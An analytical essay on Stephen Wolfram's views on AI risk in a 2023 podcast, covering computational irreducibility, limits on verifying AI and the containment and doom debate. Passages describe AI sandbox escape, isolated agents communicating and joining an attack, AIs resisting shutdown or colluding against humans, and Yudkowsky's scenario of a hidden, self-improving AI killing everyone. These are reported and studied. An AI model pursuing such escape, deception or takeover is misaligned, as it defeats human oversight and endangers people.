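# Stephen Wolfram on AI Risk and Computational Irreducibility in Lex Fridman Podcast #376 (May 2023)

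## The conversation and the idea of computational irreducibility

On 9 May 2023 the podcast host Lex Fridman published a conversation of more than four hours with Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist and physicist who runs a mathematical software company. Most of it was about ChatGPT, physics and the nature of computation, but a small part was about the dangers of artificial intelligence. Wolfram argued that people cannot fully predict or control AI systems, but said he did not expect those systems to wipe out humanity. He drew both conclusions from the idea of computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to run its steps.

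According to the episode page for Lex Fridman Podcast *#376*, Wolfram founded Wolfram Research, which makes the Wolfram Language programming system and the question-answering service Wolfram|Alpha. Since the early 1980s he has also studied very simple programs that produce complicated behaviour, and his book *A New Kind of Science* (2002) builds a general theory of science on them. Fridman, also a computer scientist, was already an admirer. When he introduced Wolfram on an earlier episode, *Stephen Wolfram*, he named that book among the most influential in his own path into computer science and AI.

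The episode's timing explains much about its questions. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, a little over five months earlier. In March 2023 Wolfram's company had connected its software to ChatGPT, so that the chatbot could use that software for calculations it would otherwise be likely to get wrong, and the first long chapter of the episode is about that connection. AI risk was also a running theme on the show that spring. The guest on 30 March was Eliezer Yudkowsky (Fridman, 2023, *#368*), a writer on superintelligent AI and the best-known proponent of the doom argument, which holds that AI much smarter than humans would by default cause human extinction. Two weeks later the physicist Max Tegmark argued on the show for a temporary halt in AI development (Lex Fridman Podcast, 2023, *Max Tegmark*). Regular listeners had heard Yudkowsky's view at length less than six weeks before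 Fridman put it to Wolfram.

The discussion of risk does not sit in one place. Wolfram first compares AI with nature, which people already live alongside without being able to predict or control it, and Fridman first asks him about Yudkowsky. Then the two men wander off into animal minds. The chapter that the Lex Fridman Podcast labels "Dangers of AI" starts at 2:06:20 and seems to begin only when Fridman comes back to the subject. It lasts a little over eight minutes, in an audio edition that the Lex Fridman Podcast's *#376* lists at four hours and nineteen minutes. Anyone who jumps straight to that chapter therefore misses about half the argument, including the comparison with nature on which much of the rest depends. (The chapter times appear to fit the audio edition. The video is about five minutes shorter, so the same passages should come roughly that much earlier in it.)

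### Rule 30, worked by hand

Wolfram's favourite example of irreducibility, Rule 30, is simple enough to run with a pencil. It is a cellular automaton that starts with a row of cells, each black (1) or white (0), and produces new rows one at a time. The colour of each new cell depends on three cells in the row above, the one directly overhead and its two neighbours. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, so a rule is a list of eight resulting colours, and there are 256 possible lists. Rule 30 is named after its list, 00011110, which is 30 in binary.

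One line of logic gives the same rule:

new cell = left XOR (centre OR right)

OR gives black when at least one of its two inputs is black, and XOR gives black when exactly one is. If the pattern starts with a single black cell and endless white cells on both sides, the first step produces three black cells. For the middle cell of the second step, the left, centre and right cells in the previous row are all black, so the OR gives 1 (black), and 1 XOR 1 gives 0 (white). The table continues for a few more steps and compares the results with Rule 90, whose formula is left XOR right.

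| Step | Rule 30 | Rule 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 111 | 101 |
| 2 | 11001 | 10001 |
| 3 | 1101111 | 1010101 |
| 4 | 110010001 | 100000001 |
| 5 | 11011110111 | 10100000101 |

You can work out row one million of Rule 90 without producing the rows before it. The number of black cells is 2 raised to the power of the number of ones in the step number's binary form. One million has seven ones in binary, so exactly 128 of the row's 2,000,001 cells are black, and a similar test on binary digits tells you which cells they are. Nobody has a method like that for Rule 30. As far as anyone knows, getting the whole row requires working through all million rows, about a trillion cells.

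Rule 30 involves no chance, so it produces the same rows every time from the same start, and each step is simple. Faster hardware isn't a shortcut, because a faster computer still goes through the steps. Irreducibility concerns how much computation the answer takes, so a process can be irreducible even when we know every detail of how it works.

Some features of Rule 30 are easy to predict, though. Its leftmost cell is always black, because the three cells above it are always white, white, black, and 0 XOR (0 OR 1) is 1. Similar reasoning works for the next few cells. The second cell from the left is always black from step 1, the third is always white from step 2, and the fourth then alternates, white on even steps and black on odd ones. In row one million, therefore, the first four cells are black, black, white, white. Wolfram uses the term "pocket of reducibility" for a feature of an irreducible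 process that one can predict without running the process.

The right-hand side looks much wilder, but it has pockets of order too. The unbroken runs of black cells at the right end of each row have lengths 1, 3, 1, 4, 1, 3, 1, 6, and so on. Rowland (2006), in *Local Nested Structure in Rule 30*, proved that this sequence is nested, with longer runs arriving at regular intervals among the shorter ones, though it never settles into a repeating cycle. *Rule 30*, a page on the amateur project site Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, reports that each diagonal line of cells parallel to the right edge repeats with a period that is a power of two. The periods soon get very long, and the 54th diagonal repeats only after 4,194,304 rows. The middle of the pattern lies one diagonal deeper at every step, so the order at the edges never reaches it.

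A system's large-scale behaviour can also be predictable when its fine detail is irreducible. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld found this for some automata by treating blocks of cells as single cells. Knowing that a system is irreducible is therefore not enough to determine which questions about it are hard. In Rule 30, for example, the left edge can be predicted but the centre apparently cannot.

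### What mathematicians have proved about Rule 30

Rule 30 seems to be irreducible, but no one can yet claim much more than that. In 2019, in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column, the sequence of cells down the middle of the pattern (1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1 and so on). He asked whether the column ever becomes periodic, whether black and white cells appear equally often in the long run, and whether finding the nth cell takes at least about n steps of computing effort. The third question is the closest to whether Rule 30 is irreducible. *Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler* still listed all three as open in October 2026.

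Direct calculation shows no repetition in the first billion steps of the centre column, but this is limited evidence, because diagonals not far from the edge of the same pattern already have periods in the millions. The proofs are more informative. Erica Jen showed decades ago that, from any finite starting pattern, at most one column of Rule 30 can ever become periodic, so the centre column could still be the exception. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, ruled out the simplest case by proving that no column can end up staying one colour for ever. If all the black cells at the start lie within w cells of the centre (for w of at least 1), the centre column can keep its first colour for at most w + 2 rows. The next case, whether a column could settle into alternating black and white, is still open.

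Condrey's proof also shows that the difficulty comes from the OR in Rule 30. Rule 90 uses only XOR, so the pattern from two black cells is the patterns from each cell laid on top of one another, which is why Rule 90 has a formula. If Rule 90 starts with one black cell on either side of a white centre, the centre stays white for ever. Under Rule 30, the OR soon turns the centre black from the same start.

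An OR does not necessarily rule out shortcuts. Rule 22 makes a cell black when exactly one of the three cells above it is black, and patterns do not simply add up under that rule either, but *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) gives a shortcut for counting the black cells in each of its rows. No one has found an equivalent for Rule 30, perhaps because none exists or because people haven't looked in the right place.

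The same paper has a result on the second prize question for a random first row. If independent fair coin flips set every cell in that row, the centre cell is black with probability one half at every later step. A lemma in the printed proof is false as stated, since a fair coin XORed with itself always gives 0, but the result still holds because Rule 30 turns a row of independent fair coin flips into another such row. The result is an average over all starting rows, so it does not settle the prize question, which is about one row with a single black cell.

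There is some evidence against small shortcuts for computing the centre column. It concerns machines that read the step number in binary, one digit at a time starting from the smallest, and then report the colour of the centre cell. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026) shows, from the first 131,072 cells, that any such machine with a fixed number of internal states would need at least 8,191 of them. This result excludes only small machines of this kind, so it is far from excluding every method.

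Two authors have announced full solutions. Das (2022) presented an analytical answer to the periodicity question in *Rule 30*, and *Rule 30 Resolved*, a manuscript posted in March 2026, offered a "structural resolution" of the whole rule. Neither has persuaded the people working on the problem, and Condrey still treated the periodicity question as unsolved in September 2026.

Wolfram's main example is therefore unproved, though it is plausible, since nobody has found a shortcut in some forty years. Computations without large shortcuts certainly exist, because Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965 that some problems need a great many steps whatever program one writes for them. But such proofs usually construct a problem for the purpose. Wolfram needs a different kind of result, one showing that a process somebody simply came across is also hard in this way.

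### Universal computers and the Principle of Computational Equivalence

His reason for believing it anyway starts from universal computers, which can carry out any computation if given the right program. An ordinary laptop is universal, apart from its limited memory. More surprisingly, so are some extremely simple systems. A Turing machine is an idealised device that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. Wolfram once offered a prize for settling whether a particular Turing machine, with two internal states and three symbols, was universal. Silicon UK's *Stephen Wolfram announces 30000 in prizes in Rule 30 contest* reports that Alex Smith proved it was, after four months of work. Matthew Cook had earlier proved the same of Rule 110, another of the 256 rules. Rule 30 has no accepted proof of universality.

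Wolfram generalised from cases like these to his Principle of Computational Equivalence, which states that almost any process whose behaviour is not obviously simple carries out computations as sophisticated as those of a universal computer. On this view, a turbulent fluid, a brain and Rule 30 all have the same level of computational sophistication, and no higher level exists.

Irreducibility is supposed to follow from the principle. Predicting a process faster than it runs means reaching in a few steps a result that the process reaches in many. That seems possible if the predictor is more sophisticated than the process, as a person with a formula is compared with Rule 90. But people, their mathematics and their computers are also processes that the principle covers. If the system they are trying to predict is already at the top level of sophistication, they have no advantage over it, and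 in general they can do no better than follow it step by step.

This argument has a gap. Universality concerns what a system can compute given enough time, and has little to do with speed. Two universal computers can each imitate the other, but the definition allows one to reach a particular answer in fewer steps. A laptop is universal, yet anyone can predict the result of a program that counts to a billion without running it. So even if Rule 30 turned out to be universal, there might still be a shortcut for predicting its behaviour from a single black cell. The inference works better as a general expectation about complicated systems than as a conclusion about any particular one.

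The principle is an unproven thesis, and it is hard to see what a proof would look like while "obviously simple" and "sophisticated" lack exact definitions. The word "almost" is needed because logicians have known since the 1950s of problems that no program can solve in every case but that still fall short of the full power of a universal computer. They constructed these problems deliberately, so Wolfram can still say that such things hardly ever arise on their own. He may be right, but the support for this is that simple systems have repeatedly turned out to be universal and that natural counterexamples are lacking.

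Wolfram places irreducibility closer to mathematics than to the familiar limits of physics. In *Intrinsic limits in science*, a note to *A New Kind of Science*, he suspects that the supposed limits from quantum measurement and chaos theory come from an incomplete analysis of the systems involved. He thinks Gödel's theorem is a better comparison. Gödel proved that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Both ideas concern what people can work out about a system whose rules they know completely, but irreducibility has no comparable proof, so the comparison makes it look slightly better established than it is.

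The idea is attractive when applied to AI because an engineer can inspect every number inside a neural network and every instruction that runs it, and still not know what it will do. If Wolfram is right, better theory will not remove that ignorance, at least for some of the questions people care about. One practical response is to limit what the program can reach instead of trying to foresee everything it will do. Programmers do this with a sandbox, a restricted environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. They can build one without predicting everything the program will do, but the restrictions must hold whatever it does.

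## Can an AI's behaviour be guaranteed?

Wolfram doubted that any sandbox could be completely reliable. He imagined asking ChatGPT to write code and run it on his computer, where it might delete all his files. This was plausible, because he had already introduced a kit for building ChatGPT plugins, and a plugin built with it could run on the user's own machine. His index page *artificial intelligence* dates the post introducing the kit to 27 April 2023, twelve days before the episode.

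Wolfram said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that "any sandbox is never going to be a perfect sandbox". His reason came from computer security and applies even if the AI isn't cunning. A protective system sophisticated enough to let a program do interesting things may itself be a universal computer, and then the right input could make it do something its designers never intended. The remark that an AI knows about sandboxes and has the tools to crack them appears to be Fridman's, though it is easy to credit to Wolfram in a transcript without speaker labels. Wolfram also rejected the idea that people can control machines because they built them. Rule 30 supports this view, since it is easy to build but apparently unpredictable at its centre.

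Those remarks are about sandboxes and control. Wolfram had dealt with guarantees directly eight weeks earlier, on 15 March. A guarantee here means an assurance, established in advance, that a system will never behave in a specified way, which is stronger than a low probability. Once a system or its environment is irreducible, wrote Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, "one will never be able to guarantee what will happen in the system". He allowed one exception, for particular reducible features, and named the price of avoiding the problem altogether. His argument has four steps:

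1. An AI that makes full use of computation is computationally irreducible.
2. Nobody can guarantee what an irreducible system will do, apart from particular reducible features.
3. "Never does anything bad" is not one of those features.
4. The only systematic way out is to make the system reducible, and that means giving up the full power of computation.

The third step is only implicit in the passage on guarantees. Later in the essay, though, Wolfram asks whether anyone could prove a theorem that an AI will never do anything "crazy", and answers that irreducibility prevents this for any realistic definition of the word. (He adds that nobody can prove it of the people in charge either.)

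### Are neural networks irreducible?

The first step was weak for the ChatGPT of March 2023, as Wolfram knew. A network of this kind passes its input once through a fixed stack of layers, without a loop, to produce one word or piece of a word. Wolfram concludes that this computation is too shallow to show irreducibility. But ChatGPT then adds the new piece to the text and feeds the text back in, which creates a loop. He suspects that this makes ChatGPT, or at least a much larger version of it, universal in a formal sense, because it could write out the successive states of a Turing machine's tape until it reached an answer. He thought it almost never did anything so deep in practice.

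Even a shallow network's behaviour can be hard to guarantee, however. Running a single pass shows what the network does with one prompt, but a guarantee has to cover every prompt. A vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces allows about 10^47 prompts of ten pieces, too many to try. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that checking a property of a common type of one-pass network over a whole range of inputs is NP-complete, which means that no known method is fast in every case. They also proved several properties of small networks built for aircraft collision avoidance. The difficulty of checking these networks came from the number of inputs and had little to do with irreducibility.

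In August 2024 Wolfram returned to the question with minimal models of machine learning. He replaced the neural network with a grid in which each cell followed one of two simple rules. To train it, he repeatedly changed the rule at a random cell and kept the change if the result was no worse. The grids learned their tasks, but usually in ways that no engineer would have designed and nobody could explain briefly. He concluded that training works by finding pieces of irreducible computation that happen to fit the task. This plausibly explains why trained networks are so hard to understand, but it is in tension with his earlier view that a single pass through a network is too shallow to be irreducible. The lack of a readable explanation also doesn't prove that there is no shortcut for predicting the result.

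Newer systems support the first step much more strongly than the grids do. Reasoning models write out long working before they answer. A model that writes 20,000 tokens runs through its layers 20,000 times, and each pass can use the results of earlier ones. Agents can also write and run programs, so an agent can run Rule 30 on an ordinary computer instead of imitating a Turing machine in prose.

It is therefore easy to make an agent's behaviour as unpredictable as Rule 30. An agent could be told to work out the centre cell of Rule 30 at step ten trillion, and to delete a certain folder if that cell is black. As far as anyone knows, there is no quick way to find out in advance whether it will try to delete the folder. Most of what agents do is probably far more predictable, but even in this case the folder's owner doesn't need a prediction. If the agent's account has no permission to delete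 the folder, and the permission system works, the agent can't delete it.

### Checking every program and checking one

The best-known mathematical result on such questions is a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953. It concerns properties of what a program computes, such as whether it correctly identifies prime numbers. Rice showed that no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has a given property of this kind, unless all programs have the property or none do. The theorem doesn't cover properties of the code itself, such as its length, which are easy to check.

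No safety checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever carry out some harmful action, because such a checker would solve the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. For any program P that does not contain the harmful action, we could write a new program that runs P and then carries out the action. The new program is harmful exactly when P stops, so a checker that could tell whether the new program is harmful could also tell whether P stops.

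Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues applied this to AI in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021). As Haider explains in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, their proof treats the AI as a program, R, that takes the state of the world, D, as input. R can carry out any computation, and D can contain any program for R to run. Deciding whether R will ever harm humans, for every possible D, therefore requires solving the halting problem. Haider concludes that complete control is unattainable and that effort should go into managing risk, with a small but non-zero rate of error.

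The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published a reply the same year, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), which accepts the mathematics but disputes what follows from it. The theorem rules out a procedure that works on every program, but engineers want to know about the particular program they are building. Likewise, no procedure settles every mathematical statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers have also proved that an entire operating system meets its specification. CSER says that none of this makes complicated AI systems predictable in practice, and calls their unintended consequences a great potential source of risk.

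I think this reply is right about Rice's theorem, but one part of it is less convincing now. CSER answered the objection that a superintelligent AI might run arbitrary programs by saying that engineers could build one that doesn't. Coding agents now exist in large part to run programs that nobody has seen before.

A different kind of checker avoids that problem, at least for some properties. It approves a program only if it can show that the program is safe, and rejects all others. Rice's theorem allows this because the checker may reject harmless programs too. The Linux operating system uses such a checker for small programs that users want to run inside its core. It accepts a program only if it can show that the program will finish and stay within its permitted memory, so programmers sometimes have to rewrite good code to get it through. Researchers have also found bugs in the checker that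 let harmful programs past.

This also matters when one AI oversees another. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram argues from his equivalence principle that AIs have no more advantage over an irreducible process than people do. That makes it hard for an overseer to foresee everything another AI will do, though blocking whatever it can't approve is easier.

Haider has a separate argument about AI systems that rewrite themselves. Suppose an AI acts only when it can prove the results will be good, and it wants to design a more powerful successor. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system of the relevant kind can't in general prove that everything it proves is true. So the first AI has trouble justifying blanket trust in a successor that uses the same system or a stronger one. This is a real difficulty for open-ended self-improvement, but the first AI might still prove something narrower about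 the successor's code, for instance that it never sends a message without a human's approval.

### Guarantees about irreducible systems

Rule 110 gives a small example of a guarantee that survives universality. In principle it can run any program, yet the pattern white, black, white, black, white can never appear in any row that it produces. (Somebody could put the pattern in the starting row by hand.)

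The proof takes a few lines. Under Rule 110, a new cell is white only if the three cells above it are all white, all black, or black-white-white from left to right. We assume the forbidden pattern does appear and look at the three cells above its middle cell.

- If all three are black, then the three cells above the pattern's left-hand cell end in black. That cell is white, so those three must all be black as well. But this puts three black cells above the black cell in between, which would have made it white.
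- Otherwise the last two of the three are white. The three cells above the pattern's right-hand cell then start with white, so they must all be white. This puts three white cells above the black cell in between, which would again have made it white.

The proof shows that no single step can produce the pattern, so it holds for any number of steps and any program Rule 110 is running, without predicting a single row. Programmers use the same method to prove that a file system never gives two files the same piece of disk. Irreducibility makes it hard to predict where a process will end up, but a guarantee may only require proving something about every step.

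Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped cells into blocks and looked for a new rule on the blocks that gives the same result as running the original rule and grouping the cells afterwards. When they found one, they could follow the blocks without keeping track of every cell. This worked even for Rule 110, and a later search found some such simplification for 240 of the 256 rules, though not for Rule 30. But a coarse description leaves out information, so a forecast of roughly how many files an agent will change next week doesn't show whether it will delete the one you need.

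Wolfram could accept all of this, because a pattern that never appears is a pocket of reducibility, and he says that every irreducible system has infinitely many such pockets. But irreducibility alone doesn't imply that safety properties lie outside them. Showing that would require a separate argument about each property.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Wolfram makes an argument of this sort about the word "bad". Somebody first has to decide what counts as bad and then express it. If they use examples, the AI will extrapolate from them unpredictably. A precise computational language would at least let people read the rules, but they would struggle to cover every case and could not work out all the consequences. Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reaches a similar conclusion from information theory, arguing that any specification of a concept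 like "harm" is bound to be incomplete.

One research programme tries to get useful guarantees without fully solving that problem. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Max Tegmark co-wrote a year after appearing on Fridman's show, describes an approach with three components. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states the property that people want, and a verifier shows that the AI satisfies the specification according to the world model. The guarantee must be quantitative, but it can be weaker than a proof that something will never happen, so "guaranteed" has a looser meaning there than in Wolfram's argument.

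A delivery cart makes a simple example. An AI steers it at up to 10 metres per second, and a separate controller brakes whenever a stationary obstacle is 10 metres ahead. If the brakes take at least 5 metres per second off the speed every second, the stopping distance is at most

10² / (2 × 5) = 10 metres.

As long as the sensor spots every obstacle in time and the AI can't override the controller, the cart never runs into one. It doesn't matter what the AI is computing or why it chose the route. The strongest case for the programme is that it can bound an AI's behaviour without predicting it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* recommends that, where feasible, the world model should allow for more outcomes than can really happen, so that the true outcome is always among those the verifier has covered. The bound then holds however irreducible the AI's inner workings are. The AI can even write the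 safety proof itself, because a simple program can check whether the proof is valid, whoever wrote it.

The cart also shows where such guarantees fail. On ice, the brakes might slow it by only 2 metres per second each second, and it would need 25 metres to stop. The proof would still be correct, but its assumptions about the road would be false. So few facts matter for a cart that engineers can list most of them. For an AI that gives medical advice or runs a company, the world model would have to include how people react to what the AI tells them, and nobody has a model of people that could support a proof.

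Work in 2026 has concentrated on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that learn a predictive model from experience while building a simplified symbolic version for a verifier to use. It points to some parts that already exist, such as learned models whose simplification error can be measured, but describes the whole as a vision. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a review citing 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate prediction is not enough to make a world model safe. Errors can also enter through observations, memory, planning or execution, and can persist when the system updates itself. Yu says researchers still need, among other things, measurements that connect how a model behaves with whether the whole system operates safely.

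Young would put some of the protection into hardware. In ongoing work he proves that even simplified forms of self-verification, in which a system checks the meaning of its own behaviour, are NP-complete. This is a much weaker obstacle than the halting problem, because a computer given enough time can always solve an NP-complete problem. His alternative is physical limits that hold whatever state the software is in, even if the AI has rewritten all the code. A mechanical speed limiter on the cart would be a simple example. Such limits can only prevent harms that somebody has managed to tie to a physical quantity.

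### How much power would a guarantee cost?

Safety would require people to give up the full power of computation, as in Wolfram's fourth step, only if the whole AI had to be reducible. The cart's AI can do any computation, and the only restriction is that it can't drive into things. An AI that designs bridges could likewise search for designs in ways nobody understands, as long as a simple program checks the loads on each one.

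The more things an AI may do, and the more ways each can go wrong, the more usefulness has to be given up to guarantee its behaviour. The most useful agents are therefore likely to have the fewest guarantees. A coding agent without internet access, for example, is safer but can't look anything up. Haider reports a related worry from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that completely isolating an AI could mean losing the benefits it was built to provide, while even a narrow channel of communication might let it escape or manipulate people.

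Wolfram's remark about sandboxes is more convincing as a warning about engineering than as a consequence of computational irreducibility. A sandbox can in principle be simple enough for someone to prove that it blocks a particular action. But the proof covers only the parts of the system that person thought to include, and people who want useful work from an agent keep giving it more access to the outside. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated with one another and that many had joined an attack on another company.

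## Does unpredictability make an AI catastrophe less likely?

Yudkowsky would accept most of Wolfram's doubts about sandboxes and guarantees, which sound like reasons to fear AI. But Wolfram thought that irreducibility also weakened the doom argument, partly because an AI would have to carry out its plans in a world it couldn't fully predict either.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky explained the doom argument at length in early 2023 on Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast. According to the show's *Full Transcript*, he thought ChatGPT wasn't smart enough to be dangerous. He worried about superintelligence, which he defined as a system that can beat any human, and human civilisation as a whole, at every cognitive task. Its estimates wouldn't be perfect, but nobody else's would be better. He compared it with a strong chess engine such as Stockfish. The engine's move may not be the best possible,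 but if you pick a different move, you'll do worse.

Such a system is dangerous if nobody chose its goals. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue that companies grow AIs instead of designing them. Training rewards an AI for how it behaves, and its makers can't choose or reliably inspect the goals it ends up with. Evolution similarly favoured ancestors who ate energy-rich food, and produced people who enjoy sweeteners with no calories. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody around who might switch you off (a tendency known as instrumental convergence), so an AI could have reason to kill people without hating them.

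On Bankless, Yudkowsky also described how an AI might kill everyone. A laboratory's AI becomes good enough to write the next AI, and the improvements compound. The AI hides this, emails instructions to companies that make DNA and proteins, and pays somebody to mix the products they send. The mixture produces tiny machines that copy themselves using sunlight and air, and a few days later everyone dies at the same moment. Yudkowsky said this is what an AI as smart as he is would do, and that a smarter one might think of something better. A flaw in the scenario therefore weakens his argument only somewhat.

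### Weather and horses

Wolfram started by comparing AIs with nature. He expected people to develop a natural science of AIs, as they have for the weather, and to steer AIs much as a rider steers a horse without knowing what it is thinking. In his March 2023 essay, he imagines AI counterparts of hurricanes and ice ages, and says that all people can do is build a civilisation to which such events don't fundamentally matter.

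Fridman objected that an AI isn't like a horse, because its abilities may grow exponentially. Horses are about as clever from one year to the next, and people have spent thousands of years breeding them to tolerate humans.

Weather is also a limited model for AI because it doesn't look for weaknesses or respond to people's defenses. A storm may tear off a loose roof tile, but it doesn't search for one or change course when you repair it. A burglar looks for a way in and tries another if you block the first. If an AI has goals that people are trying to obstruct, it is more like the burglar, and experience with storms is a poor guide to it.

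Humanity has also survived natural hazards for a long time. If natural events had a one in 10,000 chance of wiping out humanity each year, the chance of surviving for 300,000 years, roughly the age of our species, would be about one in ten trillion. The true yearly risk is therefore almost certainly lower. This record makes the risk look a little lower than it is, since nobody would be here to examine the record if humanity had died out. People have no such record with advanced AI, and a few years of living with weaker systems can't replace it.

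Wolfram concedes much of this in the essay. He says that nature could wipe us out too, but that it seems to be in some kind of equilibrium, whereas AIs are new and may be different. People evolved alongside nature for billions of years and learned which parts of it they could predict. They haven't yet found the corresponding pockets of reducibility in AIs, so he expects AIs to be more unpredictable at first. The comparison with nature is a good answer to anyone who thinks unpredictable things must be deadly, but Yudkowsky's argument is about capable systems with the wrong goals.

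### Is there always a greater intelligence?

Wolfram also compared doom arguments with the ontological argument for the existence of God. Anselm of Canterbury, an eleventh-century monk, defined God as a being so great that nothing greater can be conceived. He argued that a being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind. If God existed only in the mind, we could conceive of something greater, which contradicts the definition, so God must exist. Another monk, Gaunilo, replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of a perfect island. Wolfram similarly objected that people who argue for doom start with a simple model in which there is always a greater intelligence, and then mistake the model for reality.

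The closest match is the "intelligence explosion" that the mathematician Irving J. Good described in 1965. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), in Good's account an ultraintelligent machine starts a chain reaction by designing more powerful machines.

Even if every machine can design a greater one, the reaction may still have a limit. If the first machine scores 100 on a scale of ability and each successor is 50 per cent better, the scores run 100, 150, 225, 337.5 and so on, and eventually pass any number. But if the first improvement is 50 points and each later one is half the size of the one before, the scores run 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and so on, and never reach 200. There is always a greater machine in both cases, so Wolfram is right that "always a greater" settles very little. Real intelligence also may not fit on a single scale.

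But if the cleverest humans score 120 on this scale, the second machine overtakes them in both cases. Yudkowsky's argument requires AI to get well past human ability, and a series with an upper limit may still do that. His argument also depends on facts that researchers can investigate, such as whether AIs can design better AIs and whether training gives them unintended goals, while Anselm's was supposed to work without any observation.

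Wolfram next said that there can be no apex intelligence, meaning a system that is the most intelligent possible and best at everything. In the essay, he illustrates this with Turing machines that eventually halt. For any given length of time, some halting machine runs longer.

The simplest version of the example uses machines with two symbols that start on a blank tape. A one-state machine can take at most one step before it halts. The record for two states is six steps, and the known records for larger machines rise very quickly.

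| Number of states | Longest run before halting, in steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 107 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 |

An online group, many of them amateurs, proved the five-state record in 2024 and checked the proof by computer. Nobody knows the record for six states. There is no overall record because you can make any machine that halts run one step longer by adding a state that it enters where it would have stopped.

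Every row of the table has a champion, though. The records go on rising only because the machines are allowed to get bigger, and the computers on Earth at any moment are limited in size and number. One AI could therefore be the most capable in existence even if a better one is always possible. The table is also poor support for the idea that nobody will get far ahead, since the fifth state makes the longest run about 440,000 times longer. (Running for a long time isn't much of an ability, of course. The five-state champion spends its 47 million steps covering part of a tape with marks and then stops.)

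Even if there is no apex intelligence, one system can overpower another. Humans have driven many other species to extinction without being the most intelligent beings possible. Yudkowsky's definition of superintelligence doesn't depend on an apex, because it compares the AI with humanity and doesn't require perfect decisions. People and AIs may have the same computational sophistication, as Wolfram's equivalence principle implies, but that gives people little protection. Rule 110 can in principle calculate every move that Stockfish makes, but it would be too slow to finish a timed game.

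### Plans and unexpected corners

Wolfram's best argument is that an AI that set out to destroy humanity couldn't work out everything that would follow from its plan, because the world is full of irreducible processes. He said that such plans run into "unexpected corners", where reality doesn't behave as the simple argument assumes. The examples in the conversation were a bioweapon and an asteroid. To kill everyone, a pathogen would have to reach remote islands and submarines, and overcome the immune systems of people who happen to resist it.

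Yudkowsky's story about proteins in the post looks fragile by this standard. If a plan has ten steps and each works nine times out of ten, the plan succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. But an AI could have more than one plan, and with ten independent plans of that kind, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99 per cent. A lot therefore depends on whether people would notice the first failed attempt and could stop the AI before it tried again.

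Surprises can also make things worse. Someone could start a project that looks harmless and cause a disaster that neither they nor the AI foresaw. Irreducibility gives no reason to think that surprises will usually help the people trying to prevent a disaster.

More importantly, an outcome can be predictable even when the steps towards it aren't. A novice playing Stockfish can't predict its moves, but can predict that it will win. Yudkowsky told Bankless that a superintelligence wouldn't know all of your moves in advance either, but would have a good idea of the likely ones and would have worked out how to reply to them.

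Chess is a somewhat favourable example for this argument. The rules never change, both players can see the whole board, and an engine can practise over millions of games. An AI can't rehearse the end of humanity, and it would have to act on incomplete information about billions of people. Yudkowsky acknowledges that Stockfish plays on "a very narrow board", but expects a superintelligence to have the same kind of advantage everywhere. Wolfram's point about unexpected corners is a reasonable objection, though irreducibility doesn't determine how large the advantage would be.

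Wolfram's argument is more reassuring about extinction, the outcome that Yudkowsky predicts, than about the many terrible outcomes that fall short of it. The asteroid that hit what is now Mexico 66 million years ago killed about three quarters of all species, but some birds and mammals survived. Unexpected corners might likewise save a few million people from a disaster that killed everyone else.

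### An ecosystem of AIs

Wolfram expects that if no AI can be best at everything, there will be an ecosystem of AIs with no single winner. They would keep one another in check, much as species do, and eventually reach an equilibrium. But he warns in the essay that this may not happen in the shorter term. Companies were concentrating AI in a few large systems, which he thought could make its behaviour less stable than in an ecosystem.

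He also worries that AIs could inherit a "drive to win" from the humans they learn from and direct it against us. He proposes an AI constitution, a set of principles that would override this inherited drive until the AIs reached their own equilibrium. But he says elsewhere in the same essay that nobody could foresee all the consequences of such a constitution.

This argument has a serious problem in the short term. Yudkowsky's scenario is about the first AI to get far ahead, and an ecosystem that forms later would not protect against it. An ecosystem of AIs could also be stable without people, just as natural ecosystems stabilize again after losing species. Yudkowsky has argued elsewhere that superintelligent AIs with different goals could make deals with one another and leave humans out, since humans would have little to offer them.

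Competition could still help. Rival AIs might depend on the same courts and property rights that protect people, and so have a reason to preserve them. An AI might also expose a competitor's plot. Whether AIs would do these things depends on their goals and on how people set up the institutions around them, and Wolfram's theory of computation barely addresses either.

Twice during the conversation, Wolfram attributed his view partly to being an optimist. This seems accurate, because irreducibility gives him equally good grounds for doubting confident predictions of doom and confident predictions that things will turn out well. His expectation of the better outcome has to come from something else, which is partly temperament.

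### The 2024 debate and Wolfram's later remarks

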